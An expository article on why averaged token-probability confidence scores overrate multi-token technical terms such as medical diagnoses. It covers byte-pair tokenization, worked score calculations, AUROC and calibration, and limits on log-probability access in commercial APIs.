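# Why token-probability confidence scores fail on multi-token technical terms

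## How a language model writes a technical term

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one small piece at a time, and at every step it calculates how probable each possible next piece is. The program needs these probabilities to write the answer, so they are available without extra computation. Researchers and engineers often average the probabilities of the pieces it wrote into a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

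A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, many of which are shorter than a word. A common English word is usually one token, while a long medical name may take five or even nine. Once the model has written the beginning of such a name, the spelling nearly determines the rest, so the later tokens receive high probabilities whether or not the name is the correct answer. The average probability across all the tokens can therefore be high even if other diagnoses were almost as likely when the model began the name.

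### Tokens and how a vocabulary comes about

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens from a set vocabulary. It gives each token an ID number, which the model processes, and turns the numbers the model outputs back into text.

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) explain in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that the size of the pieces is a compromise. A vocabulary of single characters would be tiny, but it would turn texts into very long sequences, and each token would carry little meaning ("c" means less than "car"). A vocabulary of whole words would keep sequences short, but it would be huge and still have no entry for a newly named drug. Language models mostly use parts of words instead.

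Byte-pair encoding is the most common way to choose those parts. It starts from single characters and a large sample of text. It counts which two neighbouring units occur together most often, joins that pair into a new unit, counts again, and carries on until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose the entire sample consists of "pain" nine times, "main" seven times, "brain" four times, "said" three times and "migraine" once. The first six merges are then:

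| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + i | 24 | ai |
| 2 | ai + n | 21 | ain |
| 3 | p + ain | 9 | pain |
| 4 | m + ain | 7 | main |
| 5 | r + ain | 5 | rain |
| 6 | b + rain | 4 | brain |

If the procedure stops here, "pain", "main" and "brain" are single tokens, while "migraine", which appeared only once, is five: m, i, g, rain, e. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "drain", which wasn't in the sample, becomes d and rain. The model can write any word because the single letters stay in the vocabulary. The merges don't depend on meaning, so the "rain" in "migraine" is an accident of spelling, and real tokenizers often produce such accidents.

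Real vocabularies are much larger. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven byte-pair tokenizers, from the one for GPT-2 (2019, with 50,257 entries) to the one for Google's Gemma 3 (2025, with 262,145). On a sample of English web text, the newer tokenizers fitted less than 1.1 times as much text into a token as GPT-2's did, even though Gemma 3's vocabulary is five times as large. Much of the added capacity serves other languages and scripts. Gemma 3's tokenizer used on average only 5.3 percent of its vocabulary in any one language. The text-per-token average could hide some gain for rare English words, but it gives no reason to think that size alone has solved the problem of split words.

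Other ways of building a vocabulary split technical words a little differently. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compares several methods on ten short test strings, including sentences containing "Photosynthesis" and "Electroencephalography". Byte-pair encoding more often split such words into frequent fragments, while BottomUpLL tended to keep long technical units together. The total length differed only slightly, with 156 tokens for byte-pair encoding and 153 or 154 for the two versions of BottomUpLL. Splitting is therefore not specific to one algorithm, since any method that fills a limited vocabulary according to frequency will leave rare words in pieces.

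### How many tokens a word takes

The usual rule of thumb for ordinary English is that a token is about three quarters of a word, or 1.33 tokens per word. Measurements on running text are close to this. Gubler found 1.3 tokens per English word for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens in Wikipedia text for nine models, including GPT-5.4, and found about 1.4 per English word for almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 was the outlier, using roughly 50 percent more tokens per word than the median model across the 30 languages in the study.

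Words split very unevenly around an average like 1.3 tokens per word. If a hundred words of running text make 130 tokens and ninety of the words stay whole, the other ten average four tokens each. Running text consists mostly of common words, so the average can be low even when the few words that matter most in a technical answer are split into many tokens.

Roberts and colleagues tested how word frequency affects this ratio. For the 5,000 most common English words, the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini fit more words into each token than the rule of thumb predicts, and they approached it only near the ten-thousandth word. The researchers then drew 10,000 words at random from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, so obscure words were as likely to be chosen as familiar ones. The result fell to between 0.35 and 0.45 words per token, or 2.2 to 2.9 tokens per word. The type of text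 also mattered, with essays having about 25 percent more characters per token than research papers. Token counts for the same word can vary widely between models. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in Gemini, six in GPT-5 and nine in the early Llama models.

Medical vocabulary shows the splitting at its plainest. Selvadurai, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *MedEIR*, set a general tokenizer beside one that they had extended with medical words. The general one belongs to Jina, a family of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with other texts. Here are some of their cases:

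| Term | Pieces under the general tokenizer | Tokens, general | Tokens, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen | ib, up, ro, fen | 4 | 1 |
| gastroesophageal reflux | gas, tro, es, op, ha, ge, al, ref, lux | 9 | 2 |
| amoxicillin | am, ox, ici, llin | 4 | 1 |
| acetaminophen | ace, tam, ino, ph, en | 5 | 2 |
| electrocardiogram | electro, card, io, gram | 4 | 1 |
| chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | chronic, ob, st, ru, ctive, pulmonary, disease | 7 | 4 |

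All six are multi-token terms, meaning technical words or phrases that the general tokenizer splits into two or more tokens. The splits sometimes follow the word's structure, as in "electrocardiogram", but often they don't. The splits in "gastroesophageal" preserve none of its Greek roots, and one in "amoxicillin" divides "-cillin", the ending that marks the drug as related to penicillin.

This table calls for some caution because MedEIR is an embedding model, which reads text but doesn't write it, and its tokenizer uses WordPiece, a close relative of byte-pair encoding that also builds its vocabulary by merging. Selvadurai and colleagues also built their medical vocabulary around terms that the Jina tokenizer handled badly, so their examples illustrate the problem without measuring how common it is. Their count over 5,000 medical abstracts is a better guide to the overall effect. The medical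 tokenizer produced 30 percent fewer tokens there, a sizeable reduction but much smaller than the drop from nine to two for gastroesophageal reflux.

Comparable lists for the tokenizers of current generative models are hard to find, but there is indirect evidence. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models interpret drug names. One analysis traced which parts of a name influenced the answer of Meditron3, a medical model built on the general model Qwen2.5. It separated a name's first, middle, second-to-last and last tokens, so at least some of the names had four or more tokens. Together with the WordNet figures, this makes it a fair guess that an uncommon drug or disease name typically takes several tokens in most current models, though the count will vary from one tokenizer to another.

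A developer can reduce the splitting by giving medical words their own vocabulary entries. The Chinese company Baichuan did this for a generative model. *Baichuan-M1* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one tokenizer for general text, such as web pages and books, and a second, built with byte-pair encoding, for medical terminology. Baichuan merged the two into a single vocabulary of 133,120 entries. That is only about half the size of Gemma 3's, so the gain comes almost entirely from the vocabulary's contents, not its size. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly fits a byte-pair tokenizer to French documents rich in medical terms, but for models that, like MedEIR, encode text and don't generate it.

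Adding such entries to a finished model requires more training, because each token has its own learned representation inside the network. Selvadurai and colleagues had to enlarge the part of the network that holds these representations and train it on about six billion tokens of text. Baichuan trained its model from scratch. A hospital that rents a general model over the internet can do neither and must use the existing tokenizer.

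Rare words are often split into more tokens, and a model may also know less about them. Roberts and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the latitude and longitude of about 48,000 towns and cities, and compared its errors with how compactly a tokenizer encoded each name. Errors tended to be smaller for names encoded more compactly. They hypothesize that when a place is common in the training text, its name is split into fewer tokens and the model also learns more about it. If the same holds for diseases and drugs, the terms with the most tokens are also the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. A researcher who finds that confidence scores do worse on long terms therefore still has to show whether splitting or rarity is the cause.

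### Writing from left to right

A generative model writes its tokens strictly in order. At each step it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The whole calculation then runs again with one more token in view. The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, given everything before it. For the token in position i one can write this as

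p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

and everything to the right of the bar counts as known.

Neuropathy (nerve damage) and nephropathy (kidney damage) are both complications of diabetes. Jina's tokenizer splits "neuropathy" into "ne", "uro", "pathy" and "nephropathy" into "ne", "ph", "rop", "athy". Suppose a generative model used the same pieces, and a user asked it which complication best explains a patient's symptoms.

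At the first step, the model ranks "ne" against the openings of all other possible answers, such as "re", which begins "retinopathy" (damage to the retina). A high probability for "ne" would mean little at this point, because it combines the chances of the nerve answer and the kidney answer. The model chooses between those two at the second step, when it writes either "uro" or "ph". If it writes "ph", the word begins "neph", and a few words are still possible, including "nephritis". After "rop", practically the only possible continuation is "athy", so that token gets a probability near 1. This probability reflects how words that begin with "nephrop" end, and it would be the same if the patient's kidneys were perfectly healthy.

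One or two of a term's tokens distinguish it from plausible alternatives, and the rest complete its spelling. Which tokens distinguish it depends on the tokenizer and on what the alternatives are. The first token may not be enough. The painkillers acetaminophen and aceclofenac both begin with "ace" under the Jina tokenizer and differ at the second token. Some terms also have more than one distinguishing token. After "chronic", a model could still continue with "kidney disease" or "heart failure", so the "ob" in "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" is also important, and most of what follows it is easy to predict. A diagnosis such as "anticholinergic toxicity" can also have predictable tokens after the ones that distinguish it.

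Random selection adds a twist. If "uro" has a probability of 0.6 and "ph" 0.4, software that draws at random will write "ph" in four answers out of ten. In ordinary generation the model has no way to take a token back, so it completes "nephropathy" just as fluently as it would have completed "neuropathy". The only trace of the close call is a single 0.4, with tokens near 1 on the far side of it. (The figures are made up for the illustration.)

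The World Health Organization standardises the endings of many drug names to show which class a drug belongs to. For example, "-cillin" marks a kind of antibiotic. Many names share such an ending, so when a model is writing about an antibiotic, the ending that marks the drug's class may be easy to predict even if the particular drug is not.

### What a confidence score is for, and how to judge it

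The wording of a model's answer is a poor guide to when to distrust it. Mo and colleagues made up drug names by attaching real endings to meaningless beginnings ("dimicillin", for instance) and asked models ordinary patients' questions about them. Among the answers that treated the invented drug as real, only 1.8 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's expressed any uncertainty, compared with 33.6 percent of Meditron3's and 27.1 percent of OLMo 3's, both smaller models. All three models hedged more often about real drugs than about invented ones, though the difference was sometimes slight, so a reader who took hedging as a warning would have been misled.

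The simplest use of a numerical confidence score is to refer doubtful cases to a person. A clinic sets a threshold, and someone reviews any answer that scores below it. A program that reviews medical records could use the same score to flag entries that may contain an error. In a conversation, a low score can prompt the system to ask another question before it answers. The MediQ benchmark, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran on Baichuan-M1, simulates this situation by having a model talk with a patient and decide at each turn whether to ask for more information or give its final answer.

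These uses all fail if wrong answers get high scores, because nobody checks those answers. Requiring a higher score before trusting an answer doesn't solve this, since a clinic that reviews almost everything gains little from the score. The score's usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, which researchers measure in a few standard ways.

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in all but one pair (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

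AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, AUROC would still be 0.83, but a clinician who read the scores as percentages would get a very different impression. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If scores are well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers with a score of about 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its share of correct answers.

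Confidence scores can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't help find its mistakes, and its AUROC is 0.5. If another model gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, its AUROC is 1 and a threshold between the two scores would catch every error, but 0.95 is far too high for answers that are always wrong.

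Some studies instead report a correlation with accuracy, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores rise and fall with correctness. Its meaning depends on what the researchers correlated. A score may track accuracy well across groups of questions, higher for easy topics and lower for hard ones, and still fail to tell a right answer from a wrong one within a topic, as a doctor with a single patient needs it to do.

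Easy-to-predict tokens raise some answers' scores more than others, because the number of such tokens differs from one term to the next. A wrong answer with a long name may therefore score higher than a right answer with a short one, and no threshold can then accept the right answer and reject the wrong one. If these tokens raised every score by the same amount, calibration would suffer but AUROC would not change, and a clinic could compensate by setting a higher threshold. How much the uneven increase lowers AUROC depends on whether long names are also wrong more often, and the place-name result gives some reason to think they are.

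## How the scores are computed

The common confidence scores all start from the same list of numbers: the token probabilities of an answer, or of one term inside it. They differ in how they reduce that list to a single number, and the results can lie far apart. Suppose a tokenizer splits a diagnosis into five tokens, and the model gives them these probabilities as it writes:

0.20, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.90

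The figures are invented. They describe a term whose opening was only one of several possibilities and whose remaining tokens were easy to predict.

### One term, several scores

The whole-term probability is the product of the token probabilities. With n for the number of tokens and pᵢ for the probability of token i, the calculation is:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.166

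This is an ordinary probability. If the software drew every token at random according to the model's probabilities, it would write these five tokens at this point in about one run in six.

The mean token probability is the sum of the same numbers divided by n:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 4.02 / 5 = 0.804

A score of 0.804 means that if we picked one of the five positions at random, kept everything before it, and drew that token again, we would get the same token about 80 percent of the time. This describes the model, but a clinician who sees "80 percent" next to a diagnosis will probably take it to mean something else.

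The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = 0.166^(1/5) = 0.698

Five tokens with a probability of 0.698 each would give the same product as the five real probabilities. In practice, programs work with log probabilities (usually natural logarithms), because a product of several hundred small numbers can become too small for a computer to store. A log probability is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely. The five log probabilities here are −1.609, −0.051, −0.020, −0.010 and −0.105. Their average is −0.359, and its exponential is again 0.698. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) calculate their "ProbScore" this way in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*.

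Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, which here is exp(0.359) = 1.43, or 1/0.698. A model that chose evenly between two tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean more predictable text, so anyone who uses perplexity as a confidence score has to reverse the scale.

Some methods use the lowest token probability, here 0.20, instead of an average. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) includes the logarithm of this minimum among the scores it compares, separately from perplexity.

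A general scheme covers all of these. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, a comparison of 27 confidence methods on medical cases, write the scores that use token probabilities as

score = φ( ⊕ wᵢ · ψ(pᵢ) )

where ψ transforms each token probability, wᵢ is the token's weight, ⊕ combines the weighted values, and φ is a last transformation of the result. Filling in the parts gives the following family:

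| Score | Transform (ψ) | Weight | Combine (⊕) | Last step (φ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-term probability | log | 1 | sum | exponential | 0.166 |
| Mean token probability | none | 1/n | sum | none | 0.804 |
| Length-normalised probability | log | 1/n | sum | exponential | 0.698 |
| Perplexity | negative log | 1/n | sum | exponential | 1.43 |
| Lowest token probability | none | 1 | minimum | none | 0.20 |
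| Highest token probability | none | 1 | maximum | none | 0.99 |

Every score in the table treats the tokens alike before combining them. TokenSAR, another method in the comparison, instead weights each token by its relevance to the meaning.

Some of the differences in the table don't affect how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Once perplexity is reversed, it ranks answers identically to length-normalised probability, so the two have the same AUROC. Their correlations with accuracy can still differ, because correlation depends on the size of the values as well as their order.

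The mean token probability, however, can rank answers differently. A second term whose five tokens each have a probability of 0.75 has a mean of 0.75, lower than the 0.804 of the term in the example. But its length-normalised probability is higher (0.75 against 0.698), and so is its whole-term probability (0.237 against 0.166). A clinic that reviews the less certain of two diagnoses would review a different one depending on the formula.

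The score depends on which tokens are included as well as on the formula. Suppose the five-token diagnosis appears in a sentence with fifteen other tokens, each of which has a probability of 0.98. Over the whole sentence, the mean token probability is 0.94 and the length-normalised probability is 0.90, although the diagnosis is no more likely than before. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by scoring the diagnosis separately from the model's explanation of it.

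None of these formulas measures whether the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues caution that their score may reflect fluency, and an earlier experiment shows that models can be confident when they fail. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) gave French sentences to English-to-German translation programs, which tended to copy the French words with high confidence. When the researchers used length-normalised token probabilities to tell the French inputs from ordinary English ones, the AUROC was about 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the programs were usually more confident about the French inputs.

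### Why researchers divide by length

The product of the token probabilities can't rise as an answer gets longer, because no factor is greater than 1. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token answer has a probability of 0.005. The length-normalised probability is 0.9 for both. A clinic that set a threshold of 0.5 on the product would send nearly every full sentence for review, whatever its content.

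Malinin and Gales are usually cited for correcting these scores for length. They worked on machine translation and speech recognition, where one output may be several times as long as another, and they wanted to compare uncertainty across all outputs. They therefore divided each measure by the number of tokens, which gives a "rate", the information theory term for uncertainty per symbol. *MARS* (2024), a later paper on scoring answers, credits the length-normalised score to them. Earlier work had also divided by length, as they acknowledge, but inconsistently. They applied the correction to all their measures and reported that it made an important difference.

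After length normalisation, the scores no longer form a probability distribution, as *MARS* also notes. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question. One is a single token with a probability of 0.5. The other has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 1, so its probability is also 0.5. These two probabilities add up to 1, but the length-normalised scores are 0.5 and 0.71, which add up to 1.21. A score of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that the model would give that answer 71 percent of the time.

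Dividing by length can also discard useful information. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked scoring methods on question-answering datasets, using several language models to judge which answers were right. Answer length alone was among the three best methods in 31 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for perplexity. Most reference answers in these datasets were only one or two words, so a long answer may have been a sign of error. Disease names vary in length for reasons unrelated to the model's certainty, so length is probably a poorer guide to whether they are correct.

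### Token entropy and entropy over answers

All the scores so far use only the probability of the token the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the tokens it could have written instead. At a single step, with q(v) for the probability of vocabulary entry v, it is

H = −Σ q(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For a vocabulary of 200,000 entries the highest possible value is 12.2, using natural logarithms.

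Token entropy also reflects how the remaining probability is spread across other tokens. The first token of the example has a probability of 0.20, which leaves 0.80 for the others. Its token entropy is 0.50 if one other token has all of the 0.80, and 2.16 if eight others have 0.10 each. Each score in the table above is the same in both cases.

Researchers usually score a whole term by averaging its token entropies. This average depends on the number of rivals each token has, as well as on the five probabilities in the example. If each of the later tokens has one rival, the mean token entropy is 0.24 when the first token also has one rival and 0.57 when it has eight.

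Token entropy uses more information than the probability of the written token, but it can be a worse score. Malinin and Gales tested both on the combined predictions of groups of models. They replaced the least certain outputs with correct ones and measured how much the overall quality improved, on a scale from 0 (no better than replacing outputs at random) to 100 (perfect). For English-to-German translation, the probabilities of the written tokens scored 45.8 and the mean token entropy 28.1. For speech recognition on clear recordings, the gap was smaller, 65.9 against 61.2. They say this is because entropy measures the chance of an error at a position, while the probability of the written token measures the chance that this particular token is an error. A sentence usually has several good translations, so much of the entropy comes from harmless alternatives. Medical terms with accepted synonyms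 could cause the same problem.

Entropy over sampled answers is a different quantity, despite the similar name. The software puts the same question to the model several times, drawing tokens at random, and collects K complete answers. The estimate is the average negative log probability of those answers:

−(1/K) × Σ log P(answer k)

Here P(answer k) is the product of the token probabilities in answer k. Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token at one point in one answer, while this quantity measures uncertainty over whole answers. Summing the token entropies along each sampled answer and averaging the sums over enough samples gives the same value. But the token entropies from a single answer don't show what the model would have written after a different opening.

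Length normalisation changes this estimate too. Suppose the software collects three answers. Two are the same two-token term, with a probability of 0.5, and the third is the five-token term, with a probability of 0.166. Their negative log probabilities are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.80, which average to an entropy estimate of 1.06, and the long term is clearly the less likely one. Dividing each value by the answer's number of tokens gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.36, which almost removes the difference between the two terms.

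Entropy over answers also rises when a model varies its wording, unless the method first groups the answers by meaning. If half the answers are "nephropathy" and half are "kidney damage", the entropy without grouping is high even though the answers agree.

### What a short list of alternatives leaves out

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can read the probability of every vocabulary entry at every step. Commercial interfaces usually return far fewer. OpenAI's, for example, gives at most the top 20 tokens at each position, from a vocabulary of more than 200,000 (Sneiderman, 2026, *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*).

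The 20-token limit doesn't affect the product, the means, perplexity or the lowest token probability, as long as the interface returns the probability of the written token. Token entropy, however, requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the 20 visible tokens have a combined probability of 0.90. The hidden 0.10 adds at least 0.23 to the entropy, if it all belongs to one token, and at most 1.45, if it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The user can't tell which figure is closer to the true value.

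One workaround is to rescale the visible probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) does this for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, using the top 50 candidates from a vocabulary of 51,865. Rescaling treats the hidden tokens as impossible, so it usually makes the model look more certain than it is. The error is tiny when one token has a probability of 0.99, since at most 0.01 can be missing. It can be large at steps where the probability is spread over many tokens, and those steps are the most important ones for a confidence score to detect.

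A list of the 20 most probable tokens omits the correct diagnosis if that diagnosis begins with the token ranked 25th. Each alternative on the list is only a first token, such as "ne", which may begin the name of more than one disease.

### The same name for different scores

Anyone comparing published results has to check the formulas, because papers use the same name for different scores. The worst case is "maximum sequence probability". Ren and colleagues use it for the highest single token probability, which is 0.99 in the five-token example. Elsewhere it means the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of the token probabilities, 0.166 here. *MARS* calls this product "sequence probability", and Ren and colleagues also use it when they calculate entropy over sampled answers.

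Some methods take the maximum of the negative log probabilities, which corresponds to the least likely token, so this "maximum" selects the 0.20. A low result for a "maximum" score in one study may therefore not apply to a score with almost the same name in another.

Ren and colleagues use "average sequence probability" to mean the mean token probability of one answer, not an average over several sequences. Liang and colleagues call the same quantity "confidence". They also use "predictive entropy" for token entropy, while Ielanskyi and colleagues use that term for entropy over sampled answers.

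### Which models return token probabilities

Several of the leading commercial models no longer provide the log probabilities needed to compute these scores. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support them. For the other models in the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", so that the model doesn't reason at length before it replies. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't allow that setting, so it can't provide log probabilities either. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do allow it.

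A model may return log probabilities for the tokens it generates but not for the alternatives. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. Both models returned the log probability of the generated token, but requests for two or more alternatives produced a server error. The returned values were enough to calculate mean token probability but not token entropy. One user later found that GPT-5.4 did return alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

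Google has also restricted access to token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A user then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had worked for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro but suddenly stopped. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault. The reply said it was intended and applied to all 3.X models, but didn't cover Gemini 4. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected requests for token probabilities with an error.

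Reasoning would complicate these scores even if every company returned token probabilities. The probabilities of the final answer's tokens depend on the reasoning before it. If the model has already settled on "nephropathy" in its reasoning, the final answer largely repeats that word, and all its tokens may have probabilities near 1. Any doubt would then show up in the token probabilities earlier in the text, where the model first chose the diagnosis.

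Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid the restrictions on access. Hosting companies offer some of them with token probabilities. For example, DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes an interface that returns the value for each written token and up to 20 alternatives. A hospital that runs a model on its own hardware can read the full distribution and may not lose much accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' test with seven diseases, the best locally run model, Qwen-3.5, was right in 90.0 percent of cases, compared with 90.7 percent for GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may now be wider.

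Access also limits which methods researchers can test. Ren and colleagues tested all 27 methods on the open-weight Llama 3.1, but on GPT-4.1 they tested only the 11 that need just the model's text. Their evidence on token probabilities therefore comes only from Llama 3.1, which is much older and weaker than the models many people now use.

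## Why averaging over the tokens of a term raises its score

In their comparison of confidence methods, Ren and colleagues describe a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a poisoning by drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The tokenizer split the name into five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model was very uncertain about "Ant", but once it had written that token, the later ones had very high probabilities. The average was 0.754, which Ren and colleagues consider high for a wrong answer.

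If 0.754 is the arithmetic mean of the five token probabilities, the last four can't all have been close to 1, because the five add up to 3.77 and four tokens at 1 would already add up to 4. With "Ant" at 0.20, for example, the other four would average 0.89. The probability may have dropped again at "toxicity", since "Anticholinergic" can also be followed by "syndrome". Probabilities of 0.20 for "Ant", 0.57 for "toxicity" and 1 for the three tokens between them would give a mean of 0.754. If 0.754 were a geometric mean, the explanation could be simpler, with "Ant" at 0.244 and the rest at 1, but the score that Ren and colleagues call "average sequence probability" is the arithmetic mean.

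The score is misleading whether 0.754 is a geometric or an arithmetic mean. If it is the geometric mean of the five token probabilities, the probability of the whole term was 0.754⁵, or 0.244. If it is the arithmetic mean, the probability was at most 0.244, because five numbers with a given arithmetic mean have their largest product when they are all equal. Either way, the score is at least three times the probability the model gave to this diagnosis written in these tokens.

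Whether a clinic would have missed the error depends on how other answers scored. If correct answers usually averaged 0.95, a threshold of 0.85 would still have caught it. A single case can't show how other answers scored, but the same arithmetic applies to every multi-token term.

### The general result

No token in a term can have a lower probability than the whole term, because the whole-term probability is that token's probability multiplied by numbers no greater than 1. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023), a study of how well language models predict reading speed, applies this to a rare word split into two tokens. At least one of them can be expected to have a higher probability than a single token for the whole word would have. An average also can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so for every term:

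whole-term probability ≤ lowest token probability ≤ length-normalised probability ≤ mean token probability

For the earlier five-token example (0.20, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.90), the product of the probabilities is 0.166, the minimum is 0.20, the geometric mean is 0.698 and the arithmetic mean is 0.804. For a one-token term, all four are the same.

The size of the gap depends on how easy the later tokens are. In the simplest case, the first token has probability p and the other n − 1 tokens are certain. The scores are then:

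whole-term probability = p

mean token probability = (p + n − 1) / n = 1 − (1 − p) / n

length-normalised probability = p^(1/n)

mean token entropy = H₁ / n

where H₁ is the entropy at the first token. The table below uses p = 0.20 and, for the entropy, assumes that eight other openings have a probability of 0.10 each.

| Tokens in the term | Whole-term probability | Mean token probability | Length-normalised probability | Mean token entropy |
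|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

The model's uncertainty is the same in every row, and only the number of tokens changes. Averaging token entropy has the same problem, because the certain tokens have entropies of 0, which lower the average.

The mean token probability also has a minimum in this simple case. However improbable the opening is, a five-token term can't score below 0.80 or a ten-token term below 0.90. "Gastroesophageal reflux", which has nine tokens under the Jina tokenizer, would score at least 0.89. The length-normalised probability, which is a geometric mean, has no such minimum. If the opening of a five-token term has a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean falls to 0.25, while the arithmetic mean stays at 0.80. The geometric mean therefore exposes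 a very improbable token better, but it is still 0.72 when the opening has a probability of 0.20.

In some terms, the model makes a real choice at more than one token. If k of the n tokens are choices, with an average probability of a, and the rest are certain, the mean token probability is 1 − k(1 − a)/n. The mean therefore depends only on a and the share of tokens that are choices, k/n. A ten-token name with two hard choices has the same mean as a five-token name with one equally hard choice, although the model is less likely to write the longer name.

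### When the less likely diagnosis scores higher

Suppose a model could answer a question with either a one-token diagnosis that has a probability of 0.60 or the five-token diagnosis from the earlier example:

| Score | One-token diagnosis | Five-token diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-term probability | 0.60 | 0.166 |
| Mean token probability | 0.60 | 0.804 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.60 | 0.698 |

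The model is more than three times as likely to write the one-token diagnosis, but the five-token diagnosis scores higher on both averages. Software that kept the answer with the highest average from several would choose the less likely diagnosis. If the two diagnoses belonged to different patients, a clinic that reviewed every score below 0.65 would check the one-token diagnosis and accept the five-token one.

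When two diagnoses have similar probabilities, a difference of one token can reverse their order. The Jina tokenizer splits "neuropathy" (nerve damage) into three tokens and "nephropathy" (kidney damage) into four. Suppose a model gives "ne" a probability of 1, then gives "uro" 0.52 and "ph" 0.48, and gives every later token a probability of 1. Neuropathy is slightly more likely, but its mean token probability is 0.84, against 0.87 for nephropathy. The length-normalised probabilities are 0.80 and 0.83. Nephropathy scores higher because it has one more token with a probability of 1.

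Tokenization can also bias comparisons of whole-term probabilities. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) examined strings near the cutoff for inclusion in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Models gave a string significantly more probability when it was a single token than when the tokenizer split it, and the effect grew during training. Most of these experiments used fairly small models trained on English. Some of the one-token diagnosis's 0.60 could therefore come from its having its own token. But the five-token diagnosis would be the more likely of the two only if this advantage accounted for a more than threefold difference in probability.

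### What the later tokens measure

In a five-token term, the last four tokens have four fifths of the weight in the mean. Once the model has chosen the diagnosis, the probabilities of these tokens mostly reflect spelling, as with the "athy" in "nephropathy".

Counts of neighbouring tokens in text show how strongly a fragment can determine what follows it. *LiteToken* (2026) studies fragments, such as "includ", that byte-pair encoding creates on the way to longer tokens and that rarely stand alone. It finds these fragments by counting each token's neighbours in a large body of text and calculating how varied they are. After "includ", only a few continuations are likely, such as "e", "ing", "es" and "ed". These counts involve no question or patient, so the predictability comes from spelling alone. But word roots have more varied neighbours because they can occur in many different words. "Electro",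 for example, could begin "electrocardiogram" or "electroencephalogram", so the token after it may still involve a medical choice.

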